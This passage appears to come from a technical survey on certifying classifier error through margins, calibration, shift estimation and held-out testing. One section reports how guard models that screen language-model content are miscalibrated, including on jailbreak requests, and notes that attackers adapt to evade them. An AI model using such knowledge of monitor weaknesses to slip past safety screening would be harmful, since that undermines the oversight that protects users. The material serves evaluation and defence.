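For comparison, Jiang and colleagues fitted the same kind of regression to the convolutional networks using five statistics of the spectrally normalised margins from the 2017 bound. The adjusted $R^2$ was 0.73, compared with 0.89 for the best four of their own 20 numbers, so the advantage does not come only from having more numbers. They concede that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since the theoretical quantities came from work on upper limits rather than estimates. They left the residual networks out of this comparison because it was unclear which reference matrices to use. Hidden layers matter, but no single layer is enough for every network. In Jiang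 and colleagues' own regressions, the best layer alone gave 0.86 for the convolutional networks but only 0.44 for the residual networks on CIFAR-10.

These fits are strong, but estimating the regression's coefficients required networks whose test accuracy was already known. The held-out networks also closely resembled those used for the fit. Jiang and colleagues trained every configuration two or three times, so a held-out network could have a near-copy in the fitting set.

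A network with a small gap can also have a high error rate. For example, a network that labels 13% of the training images and 12% of the test images correctly has a gap of one percentage point. Jiang and colleagues got some of their small gaps by using weight penalties so strong that training accuracy fell.

The relation can be even closer when the networks are more alike. In *Distribution of Classification Margins*, Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues (2021) trained 100 networks to tell cars from birds, using the same architecture and training settings and varying only the spread of the random starting weights. They plotted each network's normalised margins in order of size, and networks with more area under the resulting curve had lower test errors.

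### Setting the margin directly

In these studies the margin was a by-product of training, so a correlation could arise because something else changed both the margin and the gap. Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, therefore set the margin themselves. Their simpler version divides by the Frobenius norm of each layer, the square root of the sum of its squared weights:

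$$\bar\gamma_F=\gamma\cdot\prod_{l=1}^{L}\frac{\sqrt{d_l}}{\lVert W_l\rVert_F}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{d_0}}{\lVert x\rVert_2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the output margin, $W_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$, $d_l$ is the number of units in that layer and $d_0$ the number of input values. To control it, they rescale every input to length $\sqrt{d_0}$ and every layer to norm $\sqrt{d_l}$, the latter after each training step. The training loss is the squared distance between the network's scores and $\alpha$ times the correct answer, coded as 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. If the loss reaches zero, every training example has a margin of exactly $\alpha$.

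Farhang and colleagues first reproduced the 2017 pattern with two networks of depth 5 and width 5,000, each trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. One had true labels and a target of $\alpha = 1$, and the other had random labels and a target of 10. When they did not control the weights, the network with true labels had the larger spectrally normalised margins. They then controlled the weights and raised the random-label target to 100. This time the network with random labels had the larger margins, but its test accuracy was 10%, the same as random guessing, while the other network reached 81%.

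In another experiment, two networks learned the same 500 correctly labelled digits with the same target margin. One of them also had to learn 1,000 digits with random labels, about 900 of which would be wrong. The two networks had nearly the same margin distribution on the 500 shared digits, but test accuracy was 35% for the network trained on the extra digits and 81% for the other. The wrong labels had the same target margin, so an auditor who checked the margins of all 1,500 examples would not have detected the problem either.

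The training method can affect test accuracy even when margins match and no labels are false. In a task with five training images and two labels, Farhang and colleagues drew random weights until a network classified all five images correctly. They then trained a second network by gradient descent to produce the same outputs, and therefore the same margins, on those images. They repeated this 1,000 times for each width, and at some widths the two kinds of network clearly differed in average test accuracy.

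These results are consistent with the 2017 theorem. The random-label network had 1,000 training images of length 28, a margin of 100, and 5,000 units per hidden layer, each with incoming weights of length 1. With the reference matrices set to zero, the main term of the bound is at least 44 even without its logarithmic factors, so the theorem allows any error rate. The experiments do refute a stronger reading of the theorem, that the network with larger normalised margins should do better on new data.

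Farhang and colleagues also found a setting in which test accuracy does depend on the margin. They trained two-layer networks on 1,000 correctly labelled digits in three experiments. The first varied the size of the starting weights with the target margin fixed at 1, the second varied the target margin with the starting weights fixed, and the third controlled the Frobenius-normalised margin with the full method. In all three, accuracy rose with the normalised margin. When they plotted accuracy against the target margin divided by the product of the layers' norms, the curves from the three experiments nearly coincided. This is better evidence of a causal effect than a correlation across already trained networks, though it comes from small networks and one data set.

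One attempt to reconcile the two sides models a trained network as a random draw from all functions that fit the training data with a given margin. In very wide networks, the scores on a new input follow a bell curve. Its centre is proportional to the margin $\gamma$ and its spread to $\sigma^L$, where $\sigma$ is the scale of the weights in each of $L$ layers. A larger normalised margin, $\gamma/\sigma^L$, makes randomness less likely to flip the predicted label. Averaging $m$ networks divides the spread by $\sqrt m$, so doubling the normalised margin should help as much as averaging four networks. In a test on classifying digits as even or odd, averages of small-margin networks matched the accuracy of single large-margin networks. Under this model, a large margin helps a typical network, but some functions with the same margin still behave badly away from the training data, and a developer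 can train a network to be one of them.

### What large comparisons found

Farhang and colleagues studied a few tasks closely. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, had earlier compared more than 40 measures across more than 10,000 networks. For their main set, they trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven training and design choices with three options each. They stopped training at the same loss, so that a measure could not succeed merely by reflecting how well a network fitted its training data.

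They scored each measure by Kendall's $\tau$, the share of network pairs that the measure ranks in the same order as the gap minus the share it ranks in the opposite order. A useful complexity measure should have a $\tau$ close to 1, and one unrelated to the gap would score about 0. For the margin, they used the tenth percentile of the output margins, which they inverted because larger margins should go with smaller gaps.

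| Measure | Overall $\tau$ | Only depth varies | Only dropout varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse output margin | 0.124 | 0.758 | −0.593 |
| Bound from spectral norms, similar to the 2017 bound | −0.537 | −0.908 | −0.762 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.934 | 0.270 |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.484 | 0.824 | 0.148 |

Ignoring ties, the spectral bound put only about 23% of pairs in the right order, so choosing the network with the lower bound would usually have meant choosing the one with the larger gap. Depth explains much of this, because each extra layer adds a factor to the product of norms, but the deeper networks had smaller gaps. The margin itself ranked about 56% of pairs correctly. It failed badly on dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, because more dropout generally went with smaller gaps but also with smaller margins.

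The path norm, which adds up the products of squared weights along every route from input to output, did better. Sharpness, the sensitivity of the training loss to changes in the weights, did best. But an overall $\tau$ can make a measure look better than it is. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues calculate that a measure based only on depth, and otherwise random, would reach 0.362, almost the same as the path norm. They therefore also averaged the results of changing one choice at a time, which lowers the depth-only measure to 0.11 and leaves the path norm at 0.311.

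Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that a theory has failed if it holds in most settings but reverses in others, and that averaging across settings hides this failure. They therefore judged each of 24 measures by its worst setting, using more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments with CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs. Every measure predicted the wrong direction of change in generalization every time for at least one kind of change to the training set-up.

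Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, norm-based measures did best when the learning rate (the step size of training) changed, and all measures did poorly when width or depth changed. A measure that predicts well on average may be enough for choosing between candidate networks, but certification is different because the user has one network and may not know which kind of setting it came from.

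### Bounds that grow as data is added

More training data normally lowers the test error, and every bound so far divides by $n$ or its square root. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, showed that many bounds can nevertheless rise as the training set grows. This can happen because the weights, and therefore $R/\gamma$, also depend on the training set. Between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, $\sqrt n$ grows tenfold, so the 2017 bound gets worse if $R/\gamma$ grows by more than that. The reliable results for training-set size in the 2020 comparison suggest that this does not happen with every measure or training method.

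Nagarajan and Kolter also proved a limit on uniform convergence, the method behind these bounds. Uniform convergence means that the training error is close to the true error for all classifiers in some set at once. They constructed tasks in which gradient descent finds classifiers with a test error below a small $\varepsilon$, and then applied uniform convergence to the smallest set they could justify, the classifiers that gradient descent produces. The resulting upper bound on the test error was still larger than $1-\varepsilon$. For example, if the classifiers err on fewer than 5% of new examples, the method can't guarantee an error below 95%. This obstacle differs from the lower bounds for voting classifiers, because here the algorithm does well but the method of proof can't show it.

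### Where matters stand in 2026

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures calculated from finished networks are fragile, meaning that small changes to training alter the measure greatly but barely affect the test error. They trained a 50-layer residual network on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, using between 100 and 50,000 training examples. With stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, the path norm, one such measure, started near 100,000 and fell steadily as data was added. With Adam, a common alternative, at the same learning rate, it dropped to about 0.1 and no longer rose or fell consistently. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it started between 100,000 and a million, then fell by a factor of about 10,000. Dividing the path norm by the margin did not remove this fragility.

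The measures also kept changing after the network had classified every training image correctly. The path norm kept rising with Adam at the higher learning rate and slowly fell with gradient descent. Zhang and Louis prove that, for networks whose output does not depend on the scale of their weights, two training schedules can yield identical predictions at every step while one makes the weights far larger. A measure based on weight size would grow enormously under that schedule.

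One reply is that measures should depend on the training algorithm, since the algorithm affects which classifier is produced. Zhang and Louis agree when the classifier's predictions change, and object only when the measures change a lot but the predictions don't. They recommend using the measures as diagnostics, not as practically tight certificates.

Non-vacuous bounds exist for neural networks. Dziugaite and Roy calculated one in 2017 by optimising a PAC-Bayes bound for a network with randomised weights, and Lotfi and colleagues obtained much tighter ones in 2022 by compressing the network. Zhang and Louis find that the main component of the compression bounds is the compressed network's training error, which is large, while the complexity term hardly changes as data is added. They conclude that such a bound may not explain why the original network generalises. If the developer deploys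 the compressed network, however, a valid limit on its error is useful as a certificate even without that explanation.

Zhang and Louis prefer a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that random weights produce a function that fits the training data. On simplified two-label versions of three image collections, the bound was close to the test error and ranked the collections correctly by difficulty. But it depends only on the architecture and the training data, so it gives the same value for a well-trained network and a badly trained one that fits the same data. It also limits the error of a randomly drawn classifier, not of the particular network in use.

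For large language models, non-vacuous bounds are recent and still far above the measured losses. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the average loss, in bits, for predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Guessing uniformly among GPT-2 Small's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits. The bound for that model is 14.84 bits with 200,000 calibration samples and a vacuous 20.11 with 32,000. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for uniform guessing. GPT-2's measured loss was 7.37 bits, equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 165 tokens, while the 14.84-bit bound is equivalent to guessing among about 29,000. The bound is therefore non-vacuous but gives little information about how well the model performs, and it applies to an average over tokens, not to the correctness of an answer.

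*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes the vacuous bounds for language models to the models' immense number of parameters, and looks instead for bounds on optimised prompts, the instructions given to a fixed model. There are $50{,}000^{100}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens, a number whose natural logarithm is 1,082. Counting them all, as in the bounds for small votes, gives a complexity term of $\sqrt{1{,}082/(2m)}$, or 2.3 with $m = 100$ labelled examples. The paper therefore uses a more informative prior, a distribution fixed in advance that favours some prompts over others.

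*Bound to Disagree* (2026) derives bounds using surrogate models that are easier to certify, while *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) derives them from the quality of a network's internal representations. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses models trained on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.

### Why a good predictor can fail on a new model

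Dziugaite and colleagues use a support vector machine to show how a statistic can track error without determining it. This linear classifier has the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Classes that lie farther apart need a shorter vector, so its length reflects how well separated the data are, but only because the algorithm keeps the vector as short as the data allow. A bound proportional to that length can then follow the true error closely. Multiplying the trained vector by ten makes the bound ten times larger, even though the classifier's predictions stay exactly the same.

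Normalising the margin removes the scale problem, but what the margin indicates still depends partly on the training algorithm. When Farhang and colleagues trained small networks in the ordinary way, a larger normalised margin went with higher accuracy. When they trained a network to reach a chosen margin on random labels, the margin reflected only their choice of target. Dropout, a different optimiser or additional layers can also change the margin and the generalisation gap in ways that were absent from the networks used to fit a regression.

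A developer who has fitted such a regression to 200 networks can reasonably use it for the next network trained by the same recipe. Checking whether it holds for another recipe requires the test accuracy of networks trained that way, and the labelled data used to measure that accuracy would also measure the new network's error directly. Requiring a large margin for approval would give developers a reason to change the recipe by training for the margin, as Farhang and colleagues did.

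## What a confidence score says about error

Unlike a margin, confidence can be computed without the correct label. If a classifier were calibrated, so that predictions made with 0.9 confidence were right 90% of the time, an operator could work out its error rate from the scores alone. But developers need labelled data to check calibration, and a classifier that is calibrated on one source of data may not be calibrated on another.

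### Calibration and how to measure it

Guo and colleagues call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1},$$

where $\hat Y$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat P$ the confidence. Of all predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80% are then correct. The probability refers to one source of data, so the same classifier can be calibrated on one source and not on another.

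Few inputs in a test set share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort the test examples into $M$ bins of similar confidence. They compare the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of examples $|B_m|$ in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

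Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 examples. It has a confidence of 0.95 on 600 of them and gets 90% of those right, 0.85 on 300 with 75% right, and 0.65 on 100 with 70% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5, 10 and 5 percentage points. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of examples, which is 6.5 points. The maximum calibration error, which Guo and colleagues suggest for high-risk uses, is the largest gap, 10 points.

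*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists expected calibration error (ECE) as the most common measure of calibration in deep learning, but ECE is noisy. In a bin of 25 examples with a true accuracy of 80%, even a perfectly calibrated classifier will show a gap of about 6 points on average between its confidence and its measured accuracy. Overconfidence on some examples in a bin can also cancel out underconfidence on others.

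Calibration must be measured on labelled examples that the classifier has not seen. A network that has memorised its training set with confidences near 1 is almost perfectly calibrated on that set, whatever its error on new data. High confidence on training data, the first premise in the argument from confidence to safety, is therefore no evidence of calibration on new data.

### Temperature scaling

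Most of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were miscalibrated, usually with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 4% and 10%. A residual network with 110 layers reached 16.5% on CIFAR-100, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy. LeNet, an older network with five layers, was less accurate but had an ECE of only 4.9%.

The proposed explanation involves the same growth in scores that inflates output margins late in training. During part of training on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss rose, because the network's predicted labels were improving as its probabilities became less accurate.

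Temperature scaling can correct this after training if the developer chooses the divisor $T$ that minimises the cross-entropy loss on labelled validation data not used in training. Suppose a network with two labels always gives its predicted label a lead of 4, or a confidence of 0.98, but is right on only 88% of the validation examples. The loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.88, which requires a lead of about 2, so $T$ is about 2.

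Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method, raised it to 25.5% because it fitted about 10,000 numbers to only 5,000 validation images. Temperature scaling makes the confidence scores match the classifier's error rate more closely, but it prevents no errors because the predicted labels stay the same.

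### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A classifier can be well calibrated and often wrong. It can also give its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones while being badly calibrated. Researchers often measure this ranking ability by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Three invented classifiers show how the properties come apart:

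| Classifier | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0% | 0.5 |
| B | 90% | 0.999 | 0.99 | 9.8% | 1 |
| C | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0% | 0.5 |

A and C are perfectly calibrated, though C makes four times as many mistakes. Neither one's confidence scores show an operator which predictions to check. B is overconfident by almost ten points, but an operator could catch all its errors by sending every prediction with confidence below 0.995 to a human.

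Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model can get a perfect ECE by ignoring its input and reporting how common each label is. The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Overconfidence raises the score, and so does failing to separate right answers from wrong ones. Classifier A scores 0.09, while a classifier of the same accuracy that reported 1 on its correct predictions and 0 on its wrong ones would score 0.

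Temperature scaling can't improve the ranking when there are only two labels. The confidence then depends only on the lead, and dividing every lead by the same number preserves their order.

### When average confidence equals accuracy

If a classifier is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. The accuracy is the average, over all confidence levels, of the probability of being right at that level, and calibration makes this probability equal to the confidence itself:

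$$P(\hat Y = Y) = E\big[P(\hat Y = Y\mid \hat P)\big] = E[\hat P].$$

A hypothetical screening classifier's only input is whether a chest X-ray shows a shadow. At one hospital, 500 of 1,000 patients are ill. A shadow appears in 450 of the ill patients and 150 of the healthy ones. The classifier predicts illness for the 600 patients with a shadow and is right for 450, so its calibrated confidence is 0.75. It predicts no illness for the other 400 and is right for 350, so its confidence is 0.875. The average confidence is 0.80, and 800 of the 1,000 predictions are correct.

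A classifier's average confidence can match its accuracy even when it is poorly calibrated. For example, a classifier might be right 80% of the time in each half of its inputs, but report a confidence of 0.6 on one half and 1.0 on the other. Its average confidence is 0.80, the same as its accuracy, but its expected calibration error (ECE) is 20%.

The equality adds little at the hospital where the developer checked the calibration, because the labelled examples used for the check also give the accuracy. It would be more useful at another hospital with no labelled data, but the proof requires the classifier to be calibrated on that hospital's patients, which nobody can check without labels.

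### Ten errors on twenty dangerous inputs

Even when calibration holds, it describes only average accuracy across inputs with the same confidence. If a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.99 to each of 1,000 inputs and makes ten errors, its accuracy is 99% and it is perfectly calibrated on those inputs. Suppose that 20 of them are dangerous, such as video frames with a pedestrian in the car's path, and that all ten errors fall on these 20. The classifier is still perfectly calibrated, but the car misses the pedestrian in half of those frames.

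The classifier is overconfident by 49 points on the 20 dangerous inputs and underconfident by one point on the other 980. These errors cancel overall, because 20 × 0.49 and 980 × 0.01 both equal 9.8. Neither temperature scaling nor a confidence threshold would help, because the classifier is equally confident on the dangerous and harmless inputs.

Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, illustrates the same problem with a prediction that is perfectly calibrated overall but not for particular values of the input. He proposes testing calibration separately within subgroups that share a meaningful feature. Such a test would expose the problem in the example above, but it requires enough labelled inputs from each subgroup. If 2% of inputs are dangerous, a random sample needs about 5,000 labelled inputs to include 100 dangerous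 ones. The tester also has to know in advance which subgroups matter.

### High confidence far from the training data

A ReLU network can be highly confident on inputs unlike anything in its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for almost every input $x$, multiplying $x$ by a large enough number brings the network's confidence arbitrarily close to 1. The proof requires only that, within each of the regions described next, no two labels' scores respond to the input in exactly the same way.

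The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and that within each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As $\alpha$ grows, the point $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the point cannot re-enter a region it has left, and since there are finitely many regions, it eventually stays in one. After that, each score changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows. The fastest-rising score eventually exceeds all the others, by a margin that grows without limit.

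For example, if a network with two labels has a final lead of $2\alpha - 1$, its confidence is 0.73 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.9999 at $\alpha = 5$. With temperature scaling at $T = 5$, the confidence still reaches 0.9999, but at $\alpha = 23$. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because the network's confidence is high when $\alpha$ is large.

The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have an upper limit, so Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on unrelated images. Their residual network for CIFAR-10 had a test error of 8.9% and an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images. Its average confidence was still 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes, and 0.83 on random noise. When they brightened noise images until the confidence reached 99.9% and then cut the pixels back to the permitted range, the network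 was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them.

They also trained networks to spread their confidence evenly over all labels on noise images and on the nearby variants that drew the highest confidence. For CIFAR-10, this lowered the average confidence to 0.10 on noise and 0.26 on house numbers without raising the test error. The average confidence stayed at 0.76 on photographs from CIFAR-100, which resemble the training images much more closely and are more like what a classifier would see in real use.

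### Calibration under distribution shift

Inputs in use more often differ slightly from the training data than have nothing to do with it, for example because a camera lens gets dirty or the light changes. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested how such changes affect calibration. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, replacing growing shares of its categorical inputs with random values.

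The study compared several methods, including temperature scaling and ensembles, which average the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starts. For each data set, the table gives the median ECE across the shifted versions, followed by the 75th percentile.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertisement clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7% / 28.8% | 10.2% / 16.4% | 9.7% / 13.5% |
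| Temperature scaling | 4.9% / 18.0% | 7.2% / 12.9% | 11.3% / 14.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% / 11.0% | 3.2% / 5.3% | 10.0% / 14.1% |

On undistorted CIFAR-10 images, temperature scaling brought the ECE of all five networks tested by Guo and colleagues below 1%. Under distortion, it still helped with photographs, but far less, and on the advertisement data it made the median ECE higher than with no correction. This follows from using the same $T$ for every input. If $T$ is set to turn a lead of 4 into a confidence of 0.88, the confidence stays at 0.88 when blur lowers the accuracy to 70% without changing the lead.

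Ensembles performed best overall, and most of their benefit came from the first five networks. They can do better partly because networks with different random starts tend to make different predictions on unfamiliar images, which lowers the averaged confidence. But their expected calibration error (ECE) also rose as the distortions grew stronger, and on the advertisement data they were no better than an uncorrected model.

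Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mixture of those classes and 60 unfamiliar ones. Even with the best method, more than 35% of the predictions made with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A score that is miscalibrated on new data can still be used to estimate how much accuracy has fallen. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method for this called average thresholded confidence. The method uses labelled data from the original source to set a threshold so that the share of examples scoring below it equals the classifier's error rate on that data. It then estimates the error on new data as the share of unlabelled examples that score below the same threshold.

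If a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 validation images, the method sets the threshold just above the 100th lowest confidence, so that 100 images fall below it. If 500 of 2,000 new images fall below that threshold, the estimated error is 25%. The estimate can be correct even if the classifier is right about some images below the threshold, as long as it is wrong about an equal number above it. For example, 60 of the 100 validation images below the threshold might be wrong and 40 right, with another 40 wrong above it. The estimate stays correct on new data if the number right below the threshold still equals the number wrong above it after the shift.

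Garg and colleagues compared the method with average confidence and with how often two networks disagree when trained on the same data from different random starts. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the new data sets in each group. They temperature-scaled all the networks on data from the original source. This version of the thresholding method replaces confidence with negative entropy, which also reflects how the network spreads probability over the other labels.

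| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected photographs | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs and artistic renditions | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, distorted photographs | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Living-17, familiar kinds of animal | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new kinds of animal | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
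| Nonliving-26, new kinds of object | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The thresholded score gave the best estimate in every row, and on ImageNet's natural shifts it was typically within a percentage point of the true accuracy. The last two rows involve subgroups missing from the training data, such as breeds of dog the network has never seen within a class of dogs. In these cases, a classifier with an estimated accuracy of 80% could easily have a true accuracy of 62%. An operator may well miss this kind of shift, because the labels have not changed.

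Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy under every shift, even with unlimited unlabelled data and complete knowledge of the source distribution. Accuracy on new data depends on how labels relate to inputs there, which unlabelled inputs do not determine. A method must therefore assume enough about the shift to determine that relation.

The X-ray classifier's error at a second hospital depends on why shadows are more common there. At the second hospital, 800 of 1,000 patients have a shadow on their X-ray, compared with 600 at the first. If more patients are ill, but shadows are as common as before among both ill and healthy patients, then about 833 patients are ill. The classifier is wrong about 83 ill patients without a shadow and 50 healthy ones with one, an error of about 13%. If instead a shadow still means a 75% chance of illness and no shadow a 12.5% chance, the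 classifier is wrong about 200 patients with a shadow and 25 without, an error of 22.5%.

The error at the first hospital was 20%, so error has fallen under the first explanation and risen under the second. The X-rays and confidences are the same under both. The confidences average 0.775, which implies an error of 22.5%. That is correct under the second explanation and too high under the first. To find out which explanation is right, somebody has to establish which patients are ill.

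Garg and colleagues identify one simple setting in which their method is reliable. In it, a linear classifier uses one informative feature and one feature that merely tends to accompany the correct label. They prove that the estimate stays accurate however often the second feature misleads, but it can be too optimistic if the range of the informative feature narrows. A certificate based on such an estimate would have to list assumptions of this kind, which unlabelled data cannot confirm.

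### Language models judging their own answers

These studies mostly used image classifiers that are small by 2026 standards. Recent measurements are often of large language models, where the confidence score can come from the probabilities of the generated words or from a number in the generated text.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score to test the stated confidence of 15 language models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Two models beat the human tester, and larger models and longer reasoning generally gave better results. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. Several reasonably accurate models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and correctly stating their chance of being right.

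On very hard problems, stated confidence can be much too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked a leading model how likely it was to resolve each of 87 open research problems in mathematics, then had it try. Its average stated probability was 62%, but it resolved only nine problems (10%). The expected calibration error (ECE) was 51%, almost exactly the difference between those two percentages, so the model was overconfident at practically every level of stated probability.

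The AUROC was 0.71, so a problem the model resolved had usually received a higher probability than one it failed to resolve. A mathematician could use the scores to decide which problems to give the model first, but not to predict how many it would solve. The Brier score was 0.35. Stating 10% for every problem would have scored 0.09, although the model could not have known to use 10% beforehand. The AUROC is especially uncertain because there were only nine successes.

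### Classifiers that screen for harmful content

Calibration directly affects safety in guard models, which classify the requests sent to a language model, or its responses, as safe or harmful. Many are themselves language models. Their confidence comes from converting their scores for the two label words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", into probabilities that sum to one.

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) of any model was 14.4% for requests and 11.4% for responses. ECE also varied widely between benchmarks. Llama-Guard, for example, had an ECE of 9% on one set of requests and 68% on another. Its ECE on responses ranged from 10.5% to 49.4% depending on which language model had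 written them.

Liu and colleagues also tested the guard model WildGuard on jailbreaks, which are requests written to get around a model's safety restrictions. Its ECE was 34.9%, even though it classified the requests well, with an F1 score of 92.8%. The F1 score combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of alarms that were justified. Attackers change their methods to get past the guard, so a developer cannot expect the next attack to resemble the data used to set a temperature.

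Reported figures for newer guard models are better, though those given here come from the papers that introduced the models. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gives an average ECE of 8.75% for its guard, LLaDA-Guard. It finds that the confidences of WildGuard and the more recent Qwen3Guard are less reliable, although both are strong classifiers. The paper also measures the share of examples that a guard gets wrong with a confidence above 90%, which is useful because operators are least likely to review confident mistakes.

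*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 4.3% for a guard that outputs only a label, and temperature scaling lowers it to 1.5%. In the same paper, 99.8% of the scores from a guard that writes out its reasoning before the verdict are practically 0 or 1. An operator who can tolerate false alarms on at most 1% of harmless content would normally raise the threshold until the alarms are rare enough, but this guard produces almost no scores between the extremes to separate with a threshold. At the 1% limit, it keeps only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful content it catches.

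Real measurements also show that a model can have a low overall ECE and still be poorly calibrated on dangerous inputs. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared language models used as content moderators and found ECEs between 12.7% and 36.8% over all content. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest and flagged too much, with an ECE of only 3% on harmful items but 73% on harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest, but its poor calibration was concentrated on the harmful items. Anyone who chose a moderator by its overall ECE would have picked OLMo-2-7B, which let through the largest share of harmful content.

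## Guarantees from a confidence score and fresh labelled data

A developer can put an upper bound on a classifier's error by testing the finished classifier on labelled examples that were not used to build it. This test does not require using the classifier's margins or trusting its confidence, but a confidence score can still identify inputs on which the classifier should not answer.

### Testing a finished classifier

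If a classifier's true error is $p$, the probability that it makes no mistakes on $n$ independent examples from the same source is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.001$, this falls to 5% at 2,995 examples. A developer who tests a classifier on that many fresh examples and finds no mistakes can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that its true error is below 0.1%. If the true error were 0.1% or higher, the classifier would pass this test at most one time in 20.

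Most classifiers make some mistakes in a test. After $e$ mistakes, the upper limit on the true error is the value $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n}{j}\,b^j(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

The left side is the probability of $e$ or fewer mistakes if the true error is $b$, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability that the limit is wrong. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. For two mistakes in 2,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, it gives 0.31%. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) call it the tightest possible limit for a single classifier in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Simpler formulas can be much looser. The lecture slides *Fondements théoriques du deep learning* (Gerchinovitz, Malgouyres and colleagues) use Hoeffding's inequality, which adds $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the measured error. With the same two mistakes, the limit becomes 3.1%, ten times as high,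 because Hoeffding's inequality does not account for how little the count of a rare event varies from sample to sample.

For the 4,000 decision stumps discussed earlier, the best margin bound needs 1.9 million training examples to reach this limit, even with its unknown constant set to one, because it has to cover every vote that training could have produced. The test covers only one classifier, which the developer fixed before drawing the data. If there are $K$ candidates, the union bound requires $K(1-p)^n$ to be at most 0.05, and the number of examples grows with $\ln K$:

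| Classifiers that the 0.1% limit must cover | Examples needed, with no mistakes |
|---|---|
| One, fixed beforehand | 2,995 |
| Any of 4,000 stumps | 11,300 |
| Any equal vote of 100 stumps drawn from the 4,000, repeats allowed | 832,000 |

The last row gives the kind of count used in the 1998 margin proof. Gerchinovitz and colleagues recommend testing after training as a practical alternative to bounds that hold for a whole class of classifiers.

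A classifier can meet the error limit and still fail the test. If its true error is 0.05%, half the limit, it has a 78% chance of making at least one mistake on 2,995 examples. To pass reliably, it needs a much lower true error, or the developer needs more examples so that a few mistakes are acceptable.

### Letting the classifier abstain

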